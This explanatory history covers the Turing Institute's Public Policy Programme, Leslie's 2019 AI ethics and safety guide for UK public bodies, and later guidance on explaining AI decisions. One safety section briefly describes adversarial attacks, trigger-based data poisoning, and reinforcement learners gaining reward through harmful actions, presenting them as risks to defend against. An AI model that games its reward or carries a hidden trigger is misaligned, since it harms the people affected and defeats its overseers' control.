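# The Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme and AI ethics in the UK public sector

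## Why the programme was founded, 2018 to 2019

The Public Policy Programme was a research group at the Alan Turing Institute in London (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. From May 2018 it helped ministries, regulators, councils and police forces use these technologies and advised them on where to be careful. It matters mostly for a guide to AI ethics and safety, published in June 2019 by David Leslie, who led its work on ethics. The government drew on the guide for its own advice to public bodies, and a dozen government departments have put it into practice, according to the Turing's account in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). Little of the programme is visible today. Both directors have left, and the newest item on the Turing's web page *Public policy impacts* dates from February 2025. The institute has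 turned towards defence and no longer lists public policy among its main research areas.

### A charity that advises the government

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, created the Turing in 2015. Eight more universities joined in 2018, according to The Conversation's profile, *Alan Turing Institute*. The institute initially covered only data science and added AI in 2017 on the government's recommendation.

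The Turing is legally a company and a registered charity with its own board of trustees, so no minister runs it, but it depends on public money to stay open. At the time of the funder's review in 2023, EPSRC paid a core grant of £15 million a year, which covered the rent, the computers, the executive, the lawyers and accountants, and part of the research. Foundations, companies and the defence and intelligence agencies also paid for particular projects. An EPSRC official sat on the board. *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from EPSRC's parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), records that the government promised the institute £100 million in 2024.

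The Turing, a charity, had never had a settled role in relation to government. The 2023 review panel found that role still undefined five years after the programme began, and thought that advising ministers on a large scale would take a mandate from higher up and much more money. But the Turing had the title of national institute and many experts, and departments asked for its help. Oxford Internet Institute's *OII’s Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018), the press release that announced the programme on 9 May 2018, lists work already under way. The Turing was advising the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) on a planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, working with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on how to explain decisions made with AI, and sharing the cost of five doctoral places with the national statistics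 office.

Helen Margetts, who became the programme's director, took a degree in mathematics and then, according to OxCAIGG's *Professor Helen Margetts OBE*, worked as a programmer and systems analyst at Rank Xerox before turning to political science. She ran the Oxford Internet Institute from 2011 to 2018. In *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, an interview with Pearson, she recalled a master's course at the London School of Economics on which nobody ever mentioned computers, although she assumed government must be full of them. Her co-founder and deputy was Cosmina Dorobantu.

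*The Turing Public Policy Programme at Leeds* (Leeds Institute for Data Analytics) lists the four aims the programme was given by its founders: to use data science and AI to inform policy-making, to improve public services, to build ethical foundations for the use of these technologies in policy-making, and to contribute to the policy that governs them. One small group was therefore to encourage government to use more AI and also to warn about its risks. The founders saw no conflict between these tasks. *AI for policy* (Dorobantu and Margetts, 2021) argued that ethics has to be "an integral part of the science behind AI", above all in systems built for the public sector.

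Academics from outside the group's own staff did most of the research. Dorobantu's slides *Rethink government with data science and AI*, with figures from autumn 2019, describe a team of seven that met hundreds of policymakers, asked which questions worried them most and what data they could access, and then matched them with academics. Seventy public bodies had come for help by then, including 13 government departments, nine local authorities and eight police forces. More than 65 researchers from ten universities were working on over 25 projects, including forecasts of London's air quality and a tool to measure hate speech online. By May 2021 the founders spoke of more than 70 researchers and more than 80 public bodies. Dorobantu later gave UKAuthority, a news site for public-sector technology, a figure of about 50 researchers, so the counts probably differ in whom they include. She said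 the Turing paid for the team out of its public grants and money won for specific programmes. That funding allowed the team to answer a department fairly quickly, and sometimes for free.

### What government lacked

The UK government was interested in AI but had few data scientists. Dorobantu counted 15 government announcements that mentioned data science or AI in 2015 and 271 in 2018. In October 2019 she searched LinkedIn for data scientists in government departments and found 37 at the Department for Education, 31 at Work and Pensions, 30 at Justice, and one at the Department of Health and Social Care. The real numbers were probably higher, since the search missed people without a LinkedIn profile, but a department with a handful of data scientists can hardly build a system or judge one that a company offers to sell it.

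Margetts (2022), in *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, traces the shortage to outsourcing. The British Post Office produced the first programmable digital computer in 1943, and government led the field for a while. Departments then handed their computing to outside firms, often in very large contracts, and lost their expertise. Dorobantu added other obstacles: public salaries that could not match private ones, the difficulty of checking what a contractor had delivered, and officials' memories of past IT disasters.

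Margetts thinks AI makes this kind of dependence worse, because an agency that buys in a system can lose the ability to account for it. Her example is the US border agency, which in 2020 could not explain the failure rates of its biometric scanners because the technology belonged to the supplier. Problems had also appeared earlier in London, where the Metropolitan Police tried out facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017. According to Dorobantu's slides, the system produced 35 matches, of which 30 were plainly wrong. Officers stopped five people. One did match a name on the wanted list, but the list was out of date and the police no longer wanted that person.

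### Rules and patterns

Most of the systems that worried and attracted the founders were trained models. Suppose, for example, that a council wants to know which restaurants to inspect first, a task that Dorobantu and Margetts suggest for AI. It has records of 10,000 past inspections. Each record holds some facts known before the inspection (months since the last visit, customer complaints, the previous hygiene rating) and the result, a pass or a fail. A program gives each fact a weight and combines the weighted facts into a score for every restaurant. It compares the scores with the results, then shifts the weights slightly so that the restaurants that failed score higher and the ones that passed score lower. It repeats this many times, and the final set of weights is the model.

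The council then tests the model on records it had kept out of the training. If the scores are accurate on those records, it scores the restaurants still waiting for a visit and inspects the highest-scoring ones first. A score of 0.7 ought to mean that about seven in ten past restaurants with that score failed, not that anyone has found a problem at this one.

An older computer system would have followed a rule that somebody wrote down, such as one visit every 18 months and another after any complaint. Margetts's view of AI in government starts from the difference between such systems and machine learning. She told Pearson that "bureaucracy itself is an algorithm", a set of rules for how an organisation behaves. Early government computers worked in the same way, with instructions of the form "if this, then do that". Machine learning instead finds patterns in data, such as those that tend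 to go with fraud. The phrase "algorithmic governance" annoys her because government by machine learning is less algorithmic than what came before. It is also harder to scrutinise, because an auditor, a court or a citizen can read a rule and object to it, whereas a data-driven system is, in her words, "like a black box".

This contrast is slightly overstated. A model with three weights, like the council's, is about as easy to read as a rulebook. Models with thousands or millions of weights are harder to understand, but a public body can often decline to use one. In her 2022 essay, Margetts sees some willingness in the public sector to choose simpler or different models for high-stakes decisions so that people can follow them. She also explains why understanding the models matters more in government. A shop that targets its customers in a biased way causes offence, but a biased decision about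 a prison sentence or a benefit claim does far more serious harm, and people rightly expect to learn how officials reached it.

The founders were nonetheless optimistic about AI in government, and set out their case in "Rethink government with AI", a comment article published in *Nature* on 9 April 2019. According to Flood (2019), in *Could AI be the only way to deliver truly personalised citizen services?*, the article begins by observing that businesses were making heavy use of the data people generate every day, while governments, which hold a great deal of it, were not. Margetts and Dorobantu blamed habit, arguing that policymakers had always relied on surveys and official statistics collected for the purpose and had no tradition of learning from records of what people actually do. Yet a vehicle-licensing authority, for example, has records of people's cars, their accidents and whether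 they pay their road tax on time.

With such records, they argued, governments could fit services to individual circumstances, for example by tailoring schooling to each child. They could forecast more accurately and plan accordingly, and send safety inspectors where the risk was highest instead of at random. They could also test a policy in a simulation before imposing it; the article cites a Bank of England model of the housing market. According to the article, the biases that machine learning reveals have existed in government for centuries, and people can address them once they are in the open. A government that used data in this way might be "more fair, transparent and responsive" than human officials.

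That last step needs more support than Flood's account of the article gives it. A model trained on biased records will reproduce the bias, and people will find it only if they look for it. The restaurant council has records only for the places its inspectors chose to visit. If they spent years visiting one neighbourhood more than the rest, most of the known failures will be there, and the model may well send inspectors back there. Margetts's later essay discusses COMPAS, a system that gives American judges a score for the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica checked it for bias in 2016 and reported racial bias, a finding that people have argued over ever since.

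By Flood's account, the *Nature* article also suggested that machine learning might use records of children's dealings with public agencies to identify those likely to drop out of school or to be at risk, so that authorities could "target scarce resources". Both founders later voiced doubts about scores of this kind. A wrong score for a restaurant wastes some of an inspector's time, but local authorities wanted to know which children were at risk of abuse. Margetts wrote in her 2022 essay that a figure of 65 per cent is "highly ambiguous" as a statement about one child. Dorobantu told UKAuthority that she was "nowhere near convinced we have the right data or tools" for such decisions. She said that councils' files over-represent minorities, and that harm to a white middle-class child takes longer to show up in them. The files also record the dangers in a family but not its strengths.

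### The guidance already in place

Civil servants already had some guidance on data ethics. In May 2016 the minister Matt Hancock had published a first version of the Cabinet Office's *Data Science Ethical Framework* (2016) and invited the public to help improve it. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of the Cabinet Office that set standards for the government's online services, held round tables on a revision. GDS reported in *Updating the Data Science Ethical Framework* (2017) that the framework was useful above all for getting data scientists and policy officials to talk to each other. In Essex, where the county council and its partners were trying to share data, the framework had helped change how people saw such projects.

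The revision came out in June 2018, a month after the Turing launched its programme, as the Data Ethics Framework. By then the work, like Hancock, had moved to DCMS. UKAuthority listed its seven principles at the time:

- start with a clear user need and public benefit
- know the relevant law and codes of practice
- use data in proportion to the need
- understand the limits of the data
- use robust practices and stay within your skills
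- be transparent and accountable about the work
- embed the use of data responsibly

The framework came with a workbook in which teams were to record their ethical decisions. Officials buying a system got a list of questions for the supplier, such as what data had trained the algorithm, how far a person could interpret it, and whether anyone other than the supplier could test its performance. The Register's *The only way is ethics* (2018) linked the framework to the civil service's struggle to recruit and keep data scientists, which meant that people without that training were handling data and needed something to check their work against.

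All this was advice, and an official who skipped the workbook broke no law. Data protection law, however, is binding. As the *Data Ethics Framework* pointed out, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Data Protection Act 2018 cover how an organisation collects, stores, shares and deletes personal data. A council that scores families therefore has legal duties whatever guidance it follows. *Data Ethics in the Public Sector* (Gates), a set of slides by a DCMS official, lists the regulation and the Freedom of Information Act under law, and fairness, bias, proportionality and accountability under ethics. Much of what troubled Margetts about machine learning falls under ethics, where officials had principles but no legal obligation.

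The framework also focused on data. It raised algorithmic bias, but the government did not widen its scope to cover AI and algorithmic technologies as such, or add safety to its principles, until the December 2025 version, according to Data in government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). In 2019, a team that wanted to know how to build a safe model, and who should check it and when, needed more specific guidance.

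GDS and the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a unit shared by DCMS and the business department, published their guide to using AI in the public sector on 10 June 2019. It had to suit the way government already ran its digital projects, which pass through fixed stages. After initial research into the problem, a team tries out designs in the alpha stage, then builds the service in beta and tests it with real users before the full launch. The two bodies worked with the Turing's programme on the ethics and safety of AI, so Leslie's guide offers values and principles along with a plan for who does which check at each stage of a project.

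## The 2019 guide to AI ethics and safety

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) is a guide for people who run AI projects in government and a companion to the Data Ethics Framework. In a little over 70 pages, it covers a project from the first idea to daily use. It defines AI ethics as a set of values, principles and techniques that apply widely accepted standards of right and wrong to the development and use of AI.

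Some projects need far more care than others. A spam filter raises fewer ethical questions than a system that looks for cancer in blood samples, and teams should fit their checks to the stakes. But even a harmless system takes money and staff away from something else, so Leslie exempted no project entirely. The guide begins with six kinds of harm:

- bias and discrimination, which a system can pick up from an unequal society, from its designers or from unrepresentative data
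- loss of autonomy and rights, when people cannot find anyone to hold responsible for a decision about them
- results that nobody can explain or justify
- invasions of privacy, through the data a system learns from or through hidden profiling
- isolation, when automation replaces human contact or personalised services narrow what people see
- unreliable, unsafe or poor-quality results, which can hurt people and waste public money

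### Values, principles and a plan

Leslie proposed three layers of guidance against these harms, each more concrete than the last. The most general are the SUM Values, so called because they "support, underwrite and motivate" responsible work. The values are to respect the dignity of individuals, connect with each other sincerely and openly, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protect social values, justice and the public interest. They draw on bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences, for its concern with the individual's autonomy, safety and fair treatment. They also draw on human rights thinking about what everyone is entitled to by law, such as equal freedom and a part in the life of the community.

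Teams use the values before building anything, to decide whether a project is ethically permissible. The values help teams discuss that question more than answer it, because they can conflict. A system that flags children at risk, for example, might be consistent with care for the children but conflict with respect for their families by intruding on them. Leslie expected such conflicts and wanted teams to discuss how to weigh the values, but did not rank them or specify when a project becomes impermissible.

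The FAST Track Principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency) apply more directly to building a system. They address the problem of who is responsible when a machine takes over part of an official's judgement. When an official turns down an application, the applicant can demand reasons and blame the official for a bad decision. A machine cannot be held responsible, so people have to take responsibility for what it does.

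Leslie's scheme gives the four principles different roles. Accountability and transparency apply to the whole project. Somebody must be responsible for every step, and the team must be able to explain and justify both the steps and the results. Fairness and sustainability are qualities of the system that those people are responsible for. A project needs both kinds of principle, because a perfectly documented system can still be discriminatory, and a team without records could not show that its system was fair.

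The process-based governance framework, the most concrete layer, is a plan for carrying out the checks. For each check, the team writes down who takes part, at which stage, when to repeat it and how to record it. For example, a child-protection team might decide that a data scientist and a social worker will look for bias in the data during the alpha phase, record what they find, and look again six months after launch. The team keeps these records in a process log, a central digital store, and can show different parts of it to different readers. The public should see as much as possible, except confidential material and details that would help people cheat the system.

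### Fairness and its rival definitions

The minimum standard of fairness is discriminatory non-harm, which applies to any system that handles social or demographic data. Leslie divides it into four parts: data, design, outcome and implementation.

Data fairness means that the data are representative, relevant, accurate and up to date. Too many records of a disadvantaged group can do as much damage as too few, a problem Dorobantu worried about in councils' files on families. Past judgements in the data, such as managers' marks for their staff, can also be prejudiced, and the model learns from them as if they were true. The team starts a Dataset Factsheet in the alpha phase and maintains it throughout the project. It records where the data came from, how people handled them, and the team's judgements about their quality.

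Design fairness covers the choices developers make about what to predict, which information to use and how to label it. A model built without data on ethnicity can still use a proxy for it, such as postcode. Implementation fairness concerns how staff use the finished system. Some trust it too much and stop noticing its mistakes, while others distrust it and ignore useful evidence. Leslie recommends training staff to avoid both habits.

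Outcome fairness is harder, because people disagree about what a fair result is. The guide has a table of six definitions that a programmer can turn into a formula. Four of them compare groups:

- demographic parity: each group receives the benefit at the same rate
- true positive rate parity: qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in each group
- false positive rate parity: the model wrongly accepts unqualified people at the same rate in each group
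- positive predictive value parity: an acceptance is equally likely to be right in each group

The remaining two concern individuals. One requires that people with similar relevant qualifications receive similar results, and the other requires that a person's result would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group.

A hypothetical example shows how the group definitions conflict. Two groups of 100 people apply for places on a course. In each group, a model accepts 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people.

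| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified people accepted | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Unqualified people accepted | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All people accepted | 45 | 24 |
| Acceptances that are right | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The model's error rates are the same for both groups, so it is fair by the second and third definitions in the list. It fails demographic parity because it accepts 45% of group A and 24% of group B. Its acceptances are also correct much more often in A. Both differences arise because the groups have different shares of qualified people. If a share *p* of a group qualifies, the model accepts 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of the group, and the proportion of acceptances that are correct is 0.8*p* divided by that sum. Both figures rise with *p*, so neither can be equal across the groups while *p* differs.

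Fixing one mismatch between the groups creates another. To accept 45 people from group B, the team would have to accept at least 25 unqualified people, because only 20 are qualified. That is 31% of the group's unqualified people, compared with 10% in group A. If the model still accepted 16 qualified people from B, it could accept only two unqualified people, or 2.5% of the group's unqualified people, for 89% of those accepted to be qualified. Even a perfect model would accept 50 people from A and 20 from B.

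Leslie calls such trade-offs "unavoidable" and leaves the choice of definition to each team, which should consider what the system is for and what is technically feasible. This is sensible, since a wrong rejection matters more in some services than in others, but it also allows a team to pick whichever definition its model already meets. As a safeguard, the team publishes a Fairness Position Statement that explains its chosen definition in plain language, so that the people affected can review it.

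### Who answers, and for what effects

Accountability consists of answerability and auditability. Answerability means an unbroken chain of responsible people, from design to use, who can explain decisions in plain language. This is hard to arrange because managers, programmers, data suppliers and front-line staff all contribute to a system and may blame one another. Auditability means the team keeps records good enough for others to check its work, and lets them examine the system in operation. Leslie prioritises accountability before launch over explanations and repairs afterwards, though a project needs both.

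Sustainability is about a system's long-term effects on people and society. The main tool is the stakeholder impact assessment, which a team carries out at three points, even for a back-office system:

- In alpha, the team considers who might suffer and whether the project is permissible. If it expects significant effects, it invites the public to comment.
- Between alpha and beta, once the team has trained and tested the model, it checks whether its first conclusions still hold. It publishes the assessment before launch and sets dates for a public consultation and a reassessment.
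- After launch, the team returns to the assessment from time to time, compares it with the system's real effects, and works out how to repair any harm.

One of the questions is whether what the model predicts is a reasonable stand-in for the project's aim. Leslie's own example is a hypothetical system that helps social workers judge the risk to a child. The aim is the child's safety, but safety is hard to measure, so the designers might have the model predict whether the authorities will remove the child from home within a certain time. Officials decide on removals, so a model that predicts them well may repeat the officials' habits and miss children whom nobody noticed, much as the restaurant model could repeat the inspectors' habits.

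### Safety

The technical side of sustainability is safety, which Leslie divides into accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. Accuracy is the proportion of cases a model gets right, which can be misleading when the event it predicts is rare. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case. Teams should therefore also measure what share of the real cases the model finds and what share of the cases it flags are real. A reliable system does what its designers intended, a secure one protects its information and keeps running under attack, and a robust one keeps working in bad conditions, including when its users make mistakes.

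Five risks threaten these goals. Concept drift occurs when the world changes and the model becomes out of date. This would happen to the council's restaurant model if delivery kitchens, which were rare in its training data, took over much of the trade. Brittleness is the tendency of complex models to fail badly in unfamiliar situations. In an adversarial attack, somebody alters an input, often imperceptibly, to cause a mistake. For example, changing a few pixels can make a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data, sometimes so that the model behaves normally until a particular input triggers the fault.

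The fifth risk comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Such a system may earn the reward through actions that harm people and that its designers did not think to forbid. Leslie suggests long simulations before launch, continuous monitoring, and a way for people to override the system or shut it down. For each kind of risk, the guide gives only an outline and refers the team to its technical staff and the research literature, so a department without such staff would get little further than the outline.

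### Explaining a decision

Transparency requires the team to justify how it built and introduced the system, explain individual outcomes in plain language, and justify those outcomes as permissible, fair and safe. These are separate tasks because a clear explanation can reveal a bad decision. For example, an applicant may understand that a model lowered their score because of their postcode and still have good grounds to object.

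How much staff must explain depends on how many human choices and social categories went into the model. Leslie compares a system that finds lesions in medical scans with the one for children at risk. The scans contain little social information, so a doctor mainly needs to know that the system is safe and reliable. The other system might use welfare records, mental health records and relatives' criminal histories, and a social worker has to work out what each means in the life of a particular family. The guide includes a standard disclaimer warning staff that the results come from data about populations and do not describe the person in front of them. Leslie calls the social worker's burden "immense". One possible purpose of the system is to relieve an overburdened service, but a social worker with too many cases may not have time to use it as the guide requires.

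Explanation is easiest with a simple model. In the equation *y* = *a* + *bx*, every increase of one in *x* changes the prediction *y* by the same amount, *b*. Simplicity has limits even here, since nobody can keep track of 10,000 such terms at once. Leslie tells teams to look first at interpretable methods such as decision trees, lists of rules and regression, which often perform very well. Black-box models, such as neural networks, suit tasks like recognising speech or classifying images. A team should use one only under these conditions:

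- it has weighed the impacts and risks in advance and found that the task justifies such a model
- extra tools can explain the results well enough for the setting and the risks
- it has a plan for who will explain what, to whom and when

The best known of those tools is LIME. It takes one decision, makes many slight variations to the inputs and records the black-box model's outputs. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving most weight to the variations closest to the original case, to show which inputs mattered most in that decision. SHAP, a tool based on game theory, measures how much the prediction changes when one input is added to each possible combination of the others, and averages the changes. The number of possible combinations of inputs doubles with each input added, and reaches 32,768 with 15 inputs.

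Leslie describes weaknesses in both LIME and SHAP. LIME has no agreed definition of "close", and a small change in the definition can produce a very different explanation. SHAP fills in missing facts with values from other records as if the facts were unrelated, although facts such as income and postcode usually go together. Another approach is to tell people what would have changed the result, for example that an applicant with two more years' experience would have got the job. This gives people something to act on, but it can miss harmful patterns inside the model.

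The guide's section on design fairness sets a stricter rule for data about people and society. Leslie writes that if models are so complex that people cannot confirm that their inferences are free of discrimination, "these models should be avoided" and the team should choose more transparent ones.

### The government's summary

In their foreword to the UK government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, published in June 2019, three ministers explained that a review over the previous winter had found that teams delivering projects needed more specific guidance. The last chapter of the print edition, issued in January 2020, summarises Leslie's guide. It covers the SUM Values, the FAST Track Principles and the governance framework in about six pages, and states that readers "should refer to the full guidance" when they put the recommendations into practice. The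 government's version leaves out most of the documents meant to make teams follow the principles, including the stakeholder impact assessment and the Fairness Position Statement. It also omits the rule against uninterpretable models for social data. The Dataset Factsheet appears in an earlier chapter, as something a team "may find useful".

### Limits of the guide

Like the Data Ethics Framework, the guide was advisory and set no penalty for teams that ignored it. Leslie points out, however, that data protection law makes fairness, accountability and transparency legal duties when a system processes personal data.

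Most of the checks are also self-assessments. The people who want to launch a system judge its fairness, safety and effects, and decide whether those effects are significant enough to consult the public at the start. Their records would help an outside auditor, but the guide does not provide for one. The strongest outside check is publishing the fairness statement and the impact assessment, which works only if somebody reads them and has the power to act. The process would help a conscientious team a great deal, but a department in a hurry could fill in the forms without changing its plans.

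The guide is mainly for teams that build and train their own models, although many departments relied on outside suppliers. A department that buys a finished system cannot complete a Dataset Factsheet unless the supplier discloses where the data came from. The guide also shows signs of haste. Leslie thanks colleagues for reviewing the text to "ambitious deadlines", and refers readers to a fifth guideline on interpretability when there are only four. Leslie also promised a workbook "shortly", but *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) records that the Turing's eight workbooks resulted from an update between 2021 and 2023.

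A larger limitation is that the guide reflects the technology of 2019. Leslie wrote mostly about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the restaurant model does. The UK government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2019) listed being "imaginative" among the things AI generally could not do. Leslie's guide applies less well to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write a letter or summarise a file. An impact assessment works as well for them as for any other system, but the fairness formulas are harder to apply because they require a yes-or-no answer that somebody can mark as right or wrong, and a case file has many acceptable summaries.

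The rule on social data is even harder to apply to language models, which have billions of weights and learned from text full of human relationships and prejudices. On a strict reading, a council could use one to search its planning rules but not to summarise a family's file for a social worker, since the model's choice of what to mention could affect the decision. To get round this, the council could try to meet the conditions for black-box models by changing the ethnicity in 1,000 files, running them again and comparing the summaries. This would be a useful test for bias in the results, but it could not confirm that the inferences themselves are sound, which the rule requires people to do.

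Asking the model to explain its output does not solve the problem either. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the "explanations" these models produce do not accurately reflect how they generated their output. If so, a social worker who passed on such an explanation would give the family a plausible but inaccurate account, and would not have completed the second of the guide's transparency tasks.

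Leslie's later work supports the concern behind the rule but doesn't say how a project team should apply the rule to a language model. In *Future Shock*, Leslie and Perini (2024) list generative AI's opacity and complexity among its serious risks, along with training data too vast for anyone to understand. They put much of the blame on weak enforcement of existing law, regulators' lack of AI expertise, and a few large companies' control over the technology. A council team can do little about these problems, but it can follow the 2019 rule and decline to use an opaque model on families' records.

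## How the ideas spread to regulators, training and the Council of Europe, 2020 to 2024

In January 2020 Leslie and three co-authors published a review of machine learning in children's social care, the service that had supplied some of the 2019 guide's hardest examples. Over the next four years the Turing also produced guidance with the data protection regulator, training workbooks for civil servants and a method for the Council of Europe. All of these built on or ran alongside the guide, but they differ considerably in how binding they are.

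### Whether to use machine learning on families

What Works for Children's Social Care, a body that gathers evidence for social workers and policymakers, wanted to know whether it was ethical to use machine learning in this field and, if so, how. The Department for Education paid for the work. For *Ethics review of machine learning in children's social care*, Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) read the existing research and combined the ethical codes of social work with those of AI. They also held a round table with 31 participants and a workshop with ten family members who had experience of the care system.

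Leslie and colleagues kept the SUM Values but adapted them to social work, so that protecting the public interest now included challenging discrimination and oppression. Under the 2019 guide, each team judges its own project. Leslie and colleagues also asked whether conditions across the service could justify any such project. They had doubts, because councils were working under austerity and organisations, staff and families were not ready for systems that affect individuals. Introducing such systems too early could harm the people involved.

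Their most serious objection concerned poverty. Poor families, and some ethnic groups, come into contact with social services far more often than others, so the facts that mark a family as disadvantaged also predict the outcomes that councils use to measure abuse and neglect. A model has to rely on those facts to predict well, so it will reproduce the inequality even if every record is accurate. Yet poverty can predict a child protection case even when it has not caused the child any harm.

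This argument is stronger against some uses than others. If a council offered free childcare to families with high scores, a wrong score would do little harm. If it sent investigators because of a wrong score, they could frighten a family away from help it needed. Leslie and colleagues suggested using the data to study why families come to need social care, or to predict what would help a family function better. They did not call for a ban, and the first of their eight recommendations was a national mandate for responsible design and use. In April 2024 the government published a milder document, *Ethics triage self-assessment tool to identify risks*, which recommends but does not require that councils complete 25 assessments before they develop an analytics tool.

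What Works then tested whether such models could make useful predictions. According to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, the What Works researchers spent 18 months building models with three to seven years of records from four English councils. The models predicted eight outcomes, such as whether a child whose case social workers had closed would return within a year and need statutory intervention. The researchers built four versions for each outcome to test whether including the text of social workers' reports helped, and how well a model performed when it could learn only from earlier records, as it would have to in practice.

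They had decided beforehand to count a model as successful if at least 65% of the children it flagged went on to have the predicted outcome. This was a lower standard than they would recommend for actual use, and no model met it. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. If 100 of 1,000 children were at risk, a model with these averages would flag 50 children, 20 of them correctly, and miss the other 80 at risk. It would classify about 890 children correctly, ten fewer than if it had flagged nobody.

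Adding the text of reports improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, who ran What Works and co-wrote the study, thought staff turnover and changes in working practice made the text unreliable over time. According to the University of Oxford's *Automating analysis*, he also said the models showed no systematic bias beyond any already in the data. That is only mildly reassuring, since the ethics review had found that the problem lay in the data.

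Jenny Coles, president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services, noted that the tests did not address whether machine learning could ever work in the service. A later study of a different outcome, *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (2025), had better results, with promising predictions from several linked sets of records, but it also found signs of possible bias.

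It is hard to find a system that the review stopped. In late 2019, before either the review or the tests came out, the London borough of Hackney abandoned a commercial system for profiling families because it had not delivered the expected benefits. Social workers had little enthusiasm for the technology anyway. When What Works polled 129 of them, only 26% supported the most popular use of prediction, and 34% opposed any use.

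### Explaining decisions to the people affected

The Turing's guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had a separate origin. An independent review of the AI industry proposed it in 2017, and the government commissioned it in April 2018, more than a year before Leslie's guide appeared. Leslie co-wrote the joint guidance, and the ICO published it in May 2020. It applies to companies as well as public bodies and is mostly about the person affected by a decision.

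ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2022), the current version, distinguishes six types of explanation:

- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language
- responsibility: who develops and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- data: what data went into the decision, and how
- fairness: what the team did to avoid bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment
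- safety and performance: what the team did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust
- impact: how the team considered and monitors the effects on the person and on society

Each type has a process part and an outcome part. If a council turned down a housing application, for example, its data explanation would cover how it had checked the quality of the training data (process) and which of the applicant's records it had used (outcome). A team that had kept the records Leslie's guide calls for would already have much of the process part.

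The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* divides the work of producing explanations into six tasks. A team first decides which explanations matter most given the service and the stakes, usually rationale and responsibility. It then collects data with those explanations in mind and builds a system it can extract them from. Next, it translates the model's statistics into everyday reasons, trains the staff who will use the results, and decides how to present everything. The ICO suggests giving people the most important explanations first and making the rest easy to find.

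Leslie's guide had mentioned data protection law, but the 2020 guidance covers it in detail. Under the General Data Protection Regulation as it then stood, an organisation that let a machine alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or a benefit, had to give the person affected meaningful information about the logic involved. The person could usually contest the decision and have a human step in. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision only in a recital, which helps to interpret the law but is not binding. The ICO and the Turing inferred from the recital that the binding articles contain the right implicitly.

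The specific rights did not cover decisions a social worker makes after looking at a score. Here the guidance applies the regulation's general principles, arguing that a decision without any explanation is unlikely to be fair or transparent. This is a reasonable reading, but it gives a family less to rely on than a specific right would. Organisations can also withhold some detail, for instance if it would help people cheat a fraud detection system, as long as they record why.

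The guidance is not a statutory code, so ignoring it is not in itself unlawful. But if an organisation breaks the underlying law, the ICO can audit it, fine it or order it to stop processing personal data. No regulator had comparable powers over everything Leslie's guide covered.

Organisations generally liked the guidance. In a consultation on the draft, 30 of the 39 who answered the question found the types of explanation clear, according to the ICO (2020). A year after publication, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’* (Hackston, 2021) described feedback from 56 organisations. They found the guidance useful but long, and some thought it suited large organisations better than small ones. Hackston, an ICO official, concluded that it was having a "material impact" on those who took part. This evidence was the participants' own opinion of the guidance, and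 a better test would compare the explanations their customers received before and after. The ICO's broader advice on AI also refers readers to the guidance for transparency, as the law firm Wiggin notes.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced a general prohibition on wholly automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system of safeguards. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026. The ICO is reviewing the 2020 guidance and must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it was still developing in May 2026. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). If the code includes the six types of explanation, they will have far more legal weight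 than they have now.

### Workbooks for civil servants

Leslie's guide set out what teams should do but came without training. The government's National AI Strategy called for an update, and Leslie's team at the Turing wrote eight workbooks. The first is an introduction, two cover sustainability, and the other five cover fairness, data stewardship, safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability.

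The Alan Turing Institute wrote the workbooks mainly for civil servants, who can take part in a workshop or run one for their colleagues. The workbooks keep the values and principles from 2019 and add group activities, instructions for whoever leads the session, and case studies. Each workbook focuses on one sector. The case studies let a team debate a fictional or past project before it makes decisions about its own.

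The Turing launched the series on 2 November 2023, the second day of the UK's international AI Safety Summit. Queen Mary University of London's *AI at a Turning Point* (2023), an account of the launch, gives the best evidence of early use. The Ministry of Justice, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, helped to pilot the workbooks, and the commission wrote some of the material on fairness. The team used feedback from the pilots, but the pilots do not show that any of the three bodies went on to build or buy a system differently.

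The speakers at the launch welcomed the workbooks but described obstacles to using them. Claire Lesko of the equality commission said that some councils had not realised at first that AI was in use within their remit. Rebeka Wilson of the Local Government Association spoke of skills gaps and a risk-averse culture. Cami Rincón of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that consultation with the people affected often falls short in practice.

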